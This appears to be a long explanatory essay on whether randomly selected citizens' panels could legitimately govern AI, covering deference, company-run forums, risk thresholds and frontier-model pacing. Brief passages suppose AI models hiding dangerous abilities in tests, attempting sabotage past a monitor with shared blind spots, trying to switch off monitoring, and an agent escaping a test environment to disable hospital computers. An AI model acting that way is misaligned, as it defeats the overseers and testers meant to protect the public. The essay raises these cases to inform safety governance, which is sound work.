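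### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that giving panels this power would require everyone else to defer to them blindly. In her sense, someone defers to a group blindly only if she has no reason to expect it to decide as she would have done with the same information. Lafont's example is a voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin. Someone who knows nothing about fishing quotas can sensibly follow an environmental group whose aims she shares, and her deference isn't blind.

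In Lafont's view, outsiders are in the same position when a panel is split. They know that some members share their values, but have no more reason to think those members are in the majority than in the minority.

This seems too strong. If the panel is a good sample and voted 65 to 35 for the ban, a typical outsider who had gone through the same process would have had roughly a 65% chance of supporting it, which gives her some reason to expect that she would have agreed. But she may know something about herself that changes the estimate. Suppose 20 of the members often discuss politics with chatbots, and only six of them supported the ban. An outsider with the same habit should put her chance of agreeing nearer 30%, although 20 people are too few for a precise figure.

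The political theorist Robert Goodin makes a similar argument about majority rule. He imagines a citizen who defers to majorities because, under certain conditions, this maximises how often she gets her way. Lafont agrees that this citizen isn't deferring blindly, but doubts that people mainly care how often they win. She thinks they care more about what is at stake when they lose. Someone who agrees with nine panels on minor rules could still reasonably reject a tenth that takes away a fundamental right.

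Deference to a panel can also distort a public vote. Lafont imagines a proposal that receives 80% of the vote when it would have had 65%, because people with no opinion copied the panel's recommendation. If those people would otherwise have stayed at home, they would have to make up about 43% of all voters:

0.57 × 65% + 0.43 × 100% ≈ 80%

Large numbers of people are unlikely to copy a panel that most of them have barely heard of, but a much smaller number doing so could change the result of a close vote.

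### Where else the authority could come from

One answer is to let panels advise but not set rules. They would then need no authority over anyone, because their influence would depend on their arguments. Lafont supports an advisory role if it helps the wider public to decide. A campaign group could use a panel's findings to challenge majority opinion, and voters could read them before a referendum. Panels could also examine new issues on which few people have a view yet, including many about AI.

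A referendum on the panel's proposal would give everyone a vote. This answers the complaint that most people were excluded, though most voters wouldn't have heard the evidence that made the panel's judgment worth having. Referendums would also be impractical for rules that need frequent revision. A country could hold one on whether chatbots may try to influence elections, but hardly on every update to the test for persuasion.

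Parliament could instead give a panel a mandate. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, suggests that deference isn't blind if citizens authorise a body and can revoke its power. Lafont replies that citizens who authorised a dictator wouldn't live in a democracy just because they could change their minds later.

That comparison is fair for a panel that could make any law, but less fair for one with a narrow mandate. If parliament bans undisclosed political persuasion by chatbots and asks a panel to choose between two forms of disclosure, elected members have made the main decision and can reverse the panel's choice. Parliaments already give unelected regulators more discretion than such a panel would have.

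Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), a post on a blog about choosing representatives by lottery, proposes pairing a randomly selected chamber with an elected one. The public could examine a bill when it reached the elected chamber, or earlier. This would answer much of Lafont's objection, but the randomly selected chamber would no longer set rules alone.

A panel should publish its reasons, whatever its role. Members might support the persuasion ban because chatbots get political facts wrong, because a few companies would gain too much influence, or because they think a machine should never try to change someone's vote. More accurate chatbots would remove the first reason but not the others. Unless the panel says which reason it relied on, nobody can tell when the rule is outdated or how to argue against it.

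Lafont makes a similar point about courts. A court gives the losing side a reasoned decision that it can use to reopen the argument later, whereas a bare vote of 65 to 35 provides no reasons.

### Is more participation the right remedy?

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, objects to the whole idea of involving more people in more decisions about AI. He gives five reasons:

- It doesn't answer a real demand for legitimacy.
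- It duplicates existing forms of governance.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

Himmelreich would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

The objection about resources is weaker against a mini-public than against mass participation. A panel of 100 that meets for 60 hours uses 6,000 hours of its members' time. Asking 50 million adults to spend one hour each would use more than 8,000 times as much. A mini-public could still be somewhat unjust, since a carer who can't get away for six days is less likely to take part, even if the organisers pay her.

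Whether a panel duplicates an existing public process depends on who would otherwise decide. A panel may add little if a parliament has debated chatbots and an accountable regulator enforces its rules. But there is no public process to duplicate when a handful of employees choose how a chatbot discusses elections with hundreds of millions of people. Himmelreich could answer that a regulator should take over that decision. That is a good long-term answer, but it leaves the employees in charge until a regulator does so.

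Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, describe eight common arguments against democratising AI as misconceptions, though they accept that it may have drawbacks. Their position is closer to Himmelreich's than the papers' titles suggest, because a panel that helped a regulator write better rules would increase public participation and could also make the administration more democratic, as Himmelreich wants.

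### When a company pays for the panel

The doubts about authority become more serious when the company that a panel might restrain has commissioned it. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports a speech by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. She made three criticisms of the processes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have run:

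- The companies set the agenda, and key questions are often off the table.
- The public's input is only advisory.
- The processes fall short of established standards. Some take place only online, use narrow samples or exclude people who know little about AI, and their effects are unclear.

Chwalisz asked whether such processes can ever amount to real oversight or are "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". She still considers them useful building blocks.

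Control of the agenda is the most damaging of the three problems because better methods can't make up for it. Meta's forum on AI glasses offered no proposal to keep the glasses out of public places, so even a perfectly representative panel with binding power could not have chosen that option.

The best defence of company processes is a comparison with what would otherwise happen. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) notes that small groups of employees often set the rules for AI behind closed doors, under pressure to move fast. A forum can raise questions that these teams miss. Siu helps to run the Stanford lab that works with Meta, so she has an interest in such forums. But she also says that voluntary experiments "aren't enough" and wants policymakers to create institutions that encourage public deliberation.

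Ovadya and colleagues add that companies understand their systems better than governments do and can act faster than regulators. Some governments are also undemocratic, so relying on them alone could leave the public with no say. These points are sound, although two members of the team work at Meta.

This defence shows that a company forum can be better than a private meeting, but not that the forum has authority over anyone else. A company can promise to obey a panel on how its own chatbot behaves, since it already has the right to decide that. It can't give the panel a right to bind its competitors or to approve risks to people who never use the product, because it doesn't have that right itself.

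A company could meet some of the criticisms by letting panel members add questions, publishing the full results and committing in advance to act on them. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that independent organisations run the processes, much as outside vendors supply election systems. Such an organisation would still want the company to hire it again, so it would be safer for a public body to choose the organisers and for the company only to pay.

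### Rules that cross borders

People around the world use the same AI systems, so the first premise, taken literally, would give nearly everyone a say. Britain has a little under 1% of the world's population, so a worldwide panel of 100 would include about one British member. A panel drawn only from Britain would exclude almost everyone affected by a decision about a global product.

Lafont separates democracy, which requires that people subject to a regulation can see themselves as its authors, from justice, which requires fair rules for our dealings with everyone we can't avoid affecting. On this view, a British panel could have a say in rules for chatbots in Britain without including Kenyans, but Britain would still have a duty not to harm people in Kenya.

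The distinction is fairly easy to apply to the persuasion ban. If a company applied the British rule everywhere because a single version is cheaper, the rule would affect Kenyan users, but the company would have made that choice, and Kenya could still pass its own law. Letting a company release a model that could help someone build a weapon is different, because the danger would cross borders even if Britain limited its rule to British territory, and Kenya couldn't protect its people by passing a different law.

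Organisers could hold panels in several countries and look for conditions that every panel supports, or invite witnesses from abroad. Ovadya and colleagues say that deliberative methods can work for populations of any size, including the whole world. But no world parliament exists to give a global panel a mandate, so governments would have to grant the mandate by treaty, and countries that refused to sign would not be bound.

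### From advice to binding power

Ovadya and colleagues set out six "Democracy Levels" to show how power could move from a government or company to the public. They took inspiration from the levels for self-driving cars, where control passes from the driver to the system. The table applies the Democracy Levels to rules on AI persuasion.

| Level | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The government or company decides alone | Officials write the rules |
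| L1 | A panel informs the decision | Officials interpret its recommendations |
| L2 | A panel writes a complete decision, which stands unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance | The panel's rules take effect by default |
| L3 | A panel makes a binding decision, if it is feasible and within its remit | Officials can't veto the rules |
| L4 | The authority commits in advance to hold binding panels whenever a set condition arises | The deployment of a model triggers a new panel |
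| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold panels | The public controls the trigger as well as the rules |

Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's forums on AI and Anthropic's public constitution at L1. Anthropic could have reached L2 by fixing in advance how it would edit and accept the public's principles, and L3 by committing to adopt them. Meta's Oversight Board is at L4 for its rulings on individual posts because they are binding and happen regularly. But the board wasn't designed to represent the public, so a high level doesn't make a body representative.

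The team also describes an imaginary British citizens' assembly on how the country should address the risks of AI persuasion. A lottery picks 100 people, balanced by region, age, gender, education and home ownership. They meet for six full days and four evenings, 60 hours in all. The government promises to respond publicly, present the recommendations to parliament and carry out those it accepts in principle as far as possible. An independent body reports on the government's progress but has little power to compel it to act.

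This assembly is at L1 by the framework's definitions. To reach L2, it would have to produce rules that officials could apply as written. Policymakers in the example still have to interpret the recommendations, so members would need legal drafters and more time. The government would also need to set its veto procedure beforehand. For instance, it might have 60 days to reject a rule and be required to publish its reasons for the independent body to examine.

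L3 would require an act of parliament, because a minister's promise doesn't bind the next minister. The act would have to define the panel's remit and say who decides whether a rule is feasible. If the government alone decided this, it could veto rules by calling them infeasible. A later parliament could still repeal the act, so the panel's rules would be less final than "binding" suggests. But the possibility of repeal also gives voters, who can't vote the panel out, a way to end its power through the parliament they elect.

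Binding power would also attract more pressure. The imaginary assembly relies partly on what applicants report about themselves, so someone could lie to improve their chances. Few people would bother for an advisory panel. A company that stood to lose billions from a binding rule would have much more reason to plant applicants or lobby members, and under simple majority voting it would need only 51 votes.

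The example assumes that most of the public barely knows about the assembly. That matters little at L1, since parliament would debate any resulting law, but at L3 people could find they have to obey a rule from a body they had never heard of.

To reach L4, the government would need money and staff to run panels whenever the trigger occurred. At L5, it would give up control over the trigger.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level isn't always better, because moving up with a weak process could bind people to a bad decision. Under their questions for choosing a level, the case for more public power is stronger when a decision has large effects on outsiders or when people distrust the authority, and weaker in emergencies and where clear law already exists.

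### Do people who lose accept the decision?

The test of a decision's authority is whether the losing side accepts it, since the winners have little reason to object. But as Lafont points out, surveys can show only whether people consider a process legitimate, not whether it is. People might accept a panel's decision because they don't know that a company wrote the question.

Members of an assembly may quite readily accept decisions they opposed. The National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome* describes a study, led by the political scientist André Blais, of an assembly of about 100 residents in June 2023. But those members had taken part in the process, unlike the wider public.

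In *Scaling Up?* (2022), Germann, Marien and Muradova tested how people outside a mini-public react to one. They gave 1,309 people in Ireland descriptions of an invented political decision that always went against the respondent's view. The descriptions varied in whether a mini-public was involved, whether the decision followed its advice, and whether parliament or a referendum had the final say.

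Involving a mini-public made respondents see the process as fairer and accept the outcome more readily, but mostly when the decision followed its advice. When the decision went against that advice, it made no difference whether parliament or the voters had overruled the panel. Referendums considerably increased perceived legitimacy with or without a mini-public. The benefits of mini-publics appeared mainly among people with little trust in politics.

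The results are harder to interpret because every respondent lost, so the panel had disagreed with them whenever politicians followed its advice and agreed with them whenever politicians rejected it. People may therefore have accepted losing more easily because informed citizens had disagreed with them, or resented it more because politicians had ignored citizens who agreed with them. Either way, the experiment offers some support for the idea that a panel can help people accept losing.

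A government that rejects a panel's advice on AI may end up with less public support than if it had never asked. Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022), in *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, gave 3,102 people in Belgium a scenario about transport policy. Support for the decision-maker, the process and the outcome was higher than for an ordinary government decision when the government adopted all of a mini-public's recommendations, and lower when it adopted none.

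People don't necessarily trust panels. Már and Gastil's *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?* (2021) studied panels that review ballot proposals in three American states. On average, respondents were unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust, though poorer people and people of colour trusted them more. In an experiment with 1,308 people, Germann found that a mini-public could substantially increase perceived legitimacy, but that even minor biases in its membership mattered. A panel on AI that attracted mostly enthusiasts could therefore lose much of this legitimacy.

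People may see a decision process as more legitimate if they learn why others disagree with them. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, ran an experiment with 181 online workers on policies such as raising the minimum wage. An AI interviewer collected personal experiences, and some participants could then explore other people's stories and hear recordings of their voices. All participants saw decisions that went against their views, but those who had explored the stories trusted the process more and rated it as more legitimate. They weren't consistently more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. The decisions would also never take effect, and someone who loses a job because of a real rule may be less forgiving.

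## Which decisions about frontier AI could such a panel take?

A panel could decide how much risk from frontier AI is worth taking, who has to prove that a model is safe, and when a company must stop. It could also limit officials' emergency powers in advance and check afterwards whether they kept to the limits. The companies that build frontier AI now make most of these decisions themselves. Measuring what a model can do, or working out why one failed, is a job for experts.

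### Who decides now

By late 2025, twelve AI developers had published safety frameworks, which describe how they identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

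All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. They often use words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them, and most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several also judge risk relative to their competitors. If each company accepts as much risk as the others do, standards could fall without anyone deciding to lower them.

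The law partly relies on developers' safety frameworks. Developers can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. But a company that has promised only to "consider" a pause could decide against one without breaking its promise.

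Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). But companies make some of the biggest decisions before a model reaches any market, when they start training it or use it to help build the next one.

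Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes an American law that would cover those earlier decisions. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and would have five parts, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026):

- Companies would assess a frontier model's risks whenever they start training it or using it internally.
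- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or release models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had kept pace.

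The wait is meant to stop AI from speeding up its own development until people lose control of it. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). During that time, Anthropic can still use the model for safety and security work.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the delays Anthropic would accept hopelessly inadequate and wants companies to stop. Häggström supposes that AI, once it starts to improve itself, might need six more generations to become far more capable. Waiting 14 days per generation would then add at most 84 days in total, and waiting 60 to 90 days would add at most 360 to 540. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that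 Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, but thinks that even Anthropic's standard of safety is far too low.

None of these people speaks for the public. Karpf (2026) wrote *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* after Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow down and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

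The table separates the value judgments in these decisions from the questions of fact.

| Decision | Who mostly decides now | Value judgment | Question of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much risk to accept | Developers | Which harms matter most, and what benefits would justify the risk | How likely each harm is |
| Whether to release a model | Developers, though the Commission can restrict it in the EU | What to do if the evidence is unclear | What the model can do and how often its safeguards fail |
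| How long to wait before it helps build the next model | Developers | How much progress to give up for better checks | How long the checks take |
| Who tests it | Developers | Whose independence the public trusts | Which testers find the most faults |
| What to do after an incident | Developers and regulators | What powers officials should have | What went wrong and whether it could happen again |

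Nearly every decision about frontier AI involves both facts and value judgments. Suppose testers find 90% of a model's serious faults in 40 days and 95% in 80. Those figures are facts that only experts can supply. Whether finding the extra 5% justifies delaying medical research by 40 days is a value judgment, and an engineer's view on it counts for no more than a nurse's.

### What to leave to experts

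If an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and disabled a hospital's computers, someone would have to find out within hours how it got in, using technical records that few people can read. A panel of 100 ordinary people would be too slow and lack the expertise.

The panel could do its work before and after the emergency. Beforehand, it could state which harms the public most wants to avoid and what officials may do to prevent them. For example, it could say that officials may order a company to switch off a model for 72 hours, but must get a judge's approval to extend the order and must publish their reasons within 30 days. Afterwards, a panel could check whether officials had kept to these limits and whether the company had promptly told them what it knew.

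#### Secrecy

A panel needs little secret information to decide which risks are tolerable. For example, its members can learn that a model would raise a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1% to 5% without learning how to make the virus.

Reviewing an incident is harder because the evidence may include security flaws and intelligence reports. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about malicious groups and society's weak points. The panel could therefore receive two incomplete accounts, each edited by an organisation under review. Amodei acknowledged the problem on the company side in his September essay, writing that Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit"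 (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

A few panel members could get security clearance, or independent evaluators could read everything and say whether the public version leaves out anything that might change the panel's verdict. The panel would have to trust these evaluators, so it would be better if the panel chose them rather than the company.

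#### Speed

The average citizens' assembly in the OECD's data took 47 weeks from its first meeting to its last. An assembly of that length that started on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei published the first essay, would finish in August 2027. By then Anthropic might have trained the model it has delayed until at least January and used it to help build another.

A panel can't approve models one at a time, but it can make rules that apply to all of them. It could, for example, bar companies from using a new model to build the next one until outside testers have finished their work, rather than for a fixed number of days. Experts would then determine how long the wait lasts, so the panel would not have to guess.

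#### Questions that mix facts and values

Some choices that look technical depend on values. Koessler and colleagues give the example of measuring how much risk a new model adds. The answer depends on whether the baseline is a world without AI or one where competitors have already released similar models. If every company assumes its competitors will be reckless, each can claim its own model adds little risk, and together they could make the world much more dangerous.

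Expert disagreement causes a similar problem. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at 99%, while fellow researcher Yann LeCun puts it at effectively zero. A panel that heard only Yampolskiy would probably reach a very different verdict from one that heard only LeCun.

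A panel that hears from experts who disagree still needs a way to combine their estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10 million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two numbers multiplied together, is about 1 in 32,000. If the highest acceptable chance is 1 in 10,000, the model would be blocked using the ordinary average but allowed using the geometric mean. Statisticians can explain both methods, but the panel could decide how cautious to be when experts disagree this much.

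### A limit of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a panel decides that each deployment of a frontier model must carry no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of a failure that kills at least 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues call such a limit a risk threshold, because it states how likely and how severe a harm may be. A capability threshold instead specifies something a model can do, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon.

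The number may sound strict, and it resembles a figure from British nuclear safety, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public is unacceptable. But that figure is about the death of one person. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite from various industries and countries range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. The panel's limit is at least 100 times as lenient if companies deploy one model a year, and more so if they deploy several. If companies deploy 100 models, each exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one grave failure is about 1%:

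1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

Even this lenient limit may be far below the risk experts think the world faces. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. The experts thought that if people carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If one such risk were exactly 10% and came equally from 100 deployments, each deployment would have about a 1 in 950 chance of causing a catastrophe, roughly ten times the panel's limit. With practical safety measures, the experts still put five risks above 10%.

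#### The tests nobody can run

To check whether a model meets the limit, testers could use the rule of three. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3 ÷ *n*. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 trials:

3 ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 10,000

The reasoning is the same as for crash-free miles, but the panel's limit applies to each deployment, so one trial is the release of a whole model. A company that released ten models a year would need 3,000 years to show that it met the limit. Testing individual conversations doesn't help much. Suppose a model will have a billion conversations, each of which could independently lead to a grave failure. To keep the total risk at 1 in 10,000, the risk from each conversation must be no more than 1 in 10 trillion, and testers would need 30 trillion conversations without a failure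 to show that.

Testers also can't let 1,000 people die to see whether a model would kill them, so they have to use simulations. Stelling and colleagues mention that AI systems might hide dangerous abilities during tests. A model that recognised the simulation could behave well 30,000 times and then behave differently after release.

The trials would also not be independent. The 30,000 copies of a model are identical, so if testers ask them all similar questions, they may miss the same flaw every time. Real users will also do things that testers haven't thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that what a frontier model can do depends on the instructions it receives, the tools it can use and the other systems it is connected to. A terrorist will search for the one question in a million that gets past the safeguards, so a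 random sample of ordinary questions is weak evidence of how the model will respond.

Other industries also have limits that nobody can test directly. American aviation rules limit the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per hour of flight. Checking this by flying a new aircraft would take three billion hours, but engineers can instead test its parts and calculate the chance that several will fail together. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

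AI developers can try something similar. If a model attempts sabotage in one task in 100, and a separate monitoring system misses one attempt in 100, sabotage succeeds in one task in 10,000, and testers need only about 300 trials to check each part. This works only if the two failures are independent. If the monitor is a similar model with the same blind spots, it might miss half the attempts, and sabotage would succeed in one task in 200. These are also rates per task, so a deployment with millions of tasks would need much stronger safeguards.

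Koessler and colleagues conclude that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether a company may go ahead. They suggest using a risk threshold mainly to help set capability thresholds, which are easier to test. Experts would work out which abilities could push the risk above the panel's limit and then test models for those abilities. If the panel set a stricter limit, experts would require safeguards sooner.

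### Evidence, burden of proof and stopping

A panel could also make decisions that don't depend on a precise estimate of risk. The most important is who has the burden of proof. Suppose that testers run 3,000 good trials without a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate is probably no higher than 1 in 1,000, but it could be above or below the limit of 1 in 10,000. The developer can't release the model if it must prove that the model is within the limit, but it can if the regulator must prove that the model exceeds the limit. The evidence is the same either way, so the outcome depends only on who has the burden of proof, which ordinary people can debate.

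The burden of proof could also depend on the possible harm. A panel might require developers to prove that a system is safe when a mistake could kill thousands of people and nobody could reverse it, but require regulators to prove that a system is dangerous when the worst outcome is a poorly written essay.

The panel could then decide what kind of evidence a developer must provide. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. A developer might argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain the model if it had that ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. For the gravest risks, a panel could require at least two of these arguments, so that one mistaken test doesn't lead directly to a disaster. Experts would judge whether the arguments were sound.

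Finally, a panel could decide when a company must stop work. It might require a halt if a model tries to switch off its monitoring, if outside evaluators lose their access, or if a capability threshold is crossed before the safeguards are ready. It would also need to decide who can allow work to resume, because a company under commercial pressure will find reasons to resume. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that risk thresholds prevent companies from deciding what risk is acceptable after they have seen the results.

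Experts seem fairly open to rules like these. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which almost 97% of experts considered it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crosses a threshold. Between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. But "third parties" could mean regulators or scientists, so the survey isn't evidence that experts want a citizens' panel to set them.

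Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, and note that American nuclear regulators have consulted the public about theirs. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) reports that elected representatives, regulators and experts have largely set American safety thresholds for other dangerous technologies, and objects that AI developers now want to set their own. A panel fits this tradition best if parliament gives it a limited mandate and a regulator turns its judgments into technical rules.

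To guide the regulator, the panel would have to settle three trade-offs that Koessler and colleagues describe:

- how much benefit would justify a given risk of harm;
- how much money, time and effort companies should spend on reducing the risk;
- whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

Many industries use two risk limits to decide how much to spend on safety. A risk above the higher limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two limits, companies must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. A panel could choose both limits and give examples of what it considers disproportionate, such as spending $1 billion to avoid one expected injury.

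### Landemore's three-tier plan

In August 2026, Landemore proposed involving far more people. The aim is a global constitution for AI, a statement of what most people want the technology to do and what it should never do. Landemore would ideally begin with in-person meetings in as many countries as possible, but thinks there may not be enough time. The plan therefore has three tiers that run at different speeds:

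1. **Consultation through AI models.** Chatbots ask their users what AI should never be allowed to do and who should govern it. AI models combine the answers into a draft within months, and can report separately on regions that disagree.
2. **Online deliberation.** Participants discuss the issues with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of the draft.
3. **Assemblies.** Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, send their results to a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

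The plan's main advantage is speed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have around a billion monthly users, so companies could ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in a week. If AI advances faster than expected, the world would at least have the first draft.

Landemore admits that the people who answer may not be representative. A larger sample won't fix this. Suppose that a billion chatbot users all answer and 70% support a proposal, but only 30% of the other seven billion people would. The consultation would report 70% support, when the true figure is 35%:

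(1 × 70% + 7 × 30%) ÷ 8 = 35%

Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without throwing the constitutions away. But women in many countries waited more than a century for the vote, and within a few years companies could build several generations of AI under a flawed constitution.

The models that write the draft have their own biases. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 frontier models with survey results from 88 countries and found that the models often held more extreme values than the average respondent. It is also hard to see how a model turned millions of answers into one text. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all.

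Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, explains how a summary can lose minority views. If 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 are worried about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood, software may file their comments under "community impact" or leave them out. Weinberg recommends showing participants how the software categorised their answers and letting them report mistakes. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports using AI in deliberation and acknowledges that the parts of such a system have worked in carefully designed settings but not yet reliably in general use.

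A global consultation would also struggle to produce anything precise enough to enforce. Participants in *Recursive Public* mostly agreed on general statements about governing AI but split over whether an AI's answers should vary with local culture. A billion people might well agree that AI should never help someone build a biological weapon, but they are much less likely to agree on who has the burden of proof when a model might be able to help, and most will never have thought about it. The consultation could help organisers choose questions for a panel, but it can't replace the panel.

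The final text wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades. Governments that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or computer chips. Someone would have to organise those penalties, though, and the countries that make the most advanced AI may be the hardest to punish.

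### Global, national or local?

A global assembly of 100 people chosen in proportion to population would have about four American members. That would be fair to the rest of the world, which shares the risks of American models. But the American government would have little reason to give such an assembly power over its companies.

The members would also need interpreters, and would have to learn from witnesses whom people in very different countries trust. Landemore's third tier reduces the problem by holding national assemblies first. If panels in India, Nigeria, Brazil and the United States all decided that developers should have to prove their models safe, a global assembly could start from that agreement and spend its time on the remaining disputes.

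In a piece published by DemNext, Stefaan Verhulst and Claudia Chwalisz argue instead for local and regional public engagement in governing AI. Local panels suit decisions with local effects, such as whether a city should use AI to allocate housing. They are less suited to setting limits on frontier models, whose dangers cross borders. But a city panel could decide what safety evidence the city requires before buying a model, and large customers can influence what developers test.

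National panels seem the most practical place to start for frontier AI. A national parliament can give a panel a mandate, and an American panel would have the most influence because so many leading companies are based there. Amodei's proposal would allow states to go further than federal law in most areas, so California could set up a panel before Congress did.

### A standing panel or a single event?

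Advice about AI can go out of date quickly. According to Ball, Amodei's September essay argues that the models of 2023 could not act as coherent agents, deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. A panel that heard this from experts in 2023 could reasonably have set few limits on AI agents, but its members would probably want to reconsider three years later.

Judgments about harm should last longer than judgments about particular systems. A panel that decided how great a risk of 1,000 deaths is tolerable wouldn't have to reconsider just because a new model writes better software. Koessler and colleagues see this as an advantage of risk thresholds, which leave companies and regulators free to change their safety measures as the technology changes. A single panel could therefore set the main limits for several years, but someone would have to apply them to abilities its members had never heard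 of.

A smaller standing panel could do this. If 60 members met for one eight-hour day each month, they would spend a total of 5,760 hours a year, slightly less than the 6,000 hours spent by a single panel of 100 people who met for 60 hours each. The standing panel's members would already understand the subject, so they could meet at short notice, perhaps even within the 14 days that Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve the next.

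Fewer people can commit to a year than to a few weekends, so a year-long panel would be less representative. Companies would also have longer to lobby the members, and members might come to think like the officials and experts they meet every month. Replacing 20 of the 60 members every four months would limit each person to a year, while two-thirds of the panel would always have some experience. Organisers could also keep members' names private until they leave.

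The two designs work well together. A large panel could set the limits every three years. Between those panels, the standing panel could decide how the limits apply and call a new large panel early if something important changes, such as a model first crossing a capability threshold. Outside testers would have to run the test for that threshold, because a company that ran its own could delay the new panel by delaying the test.
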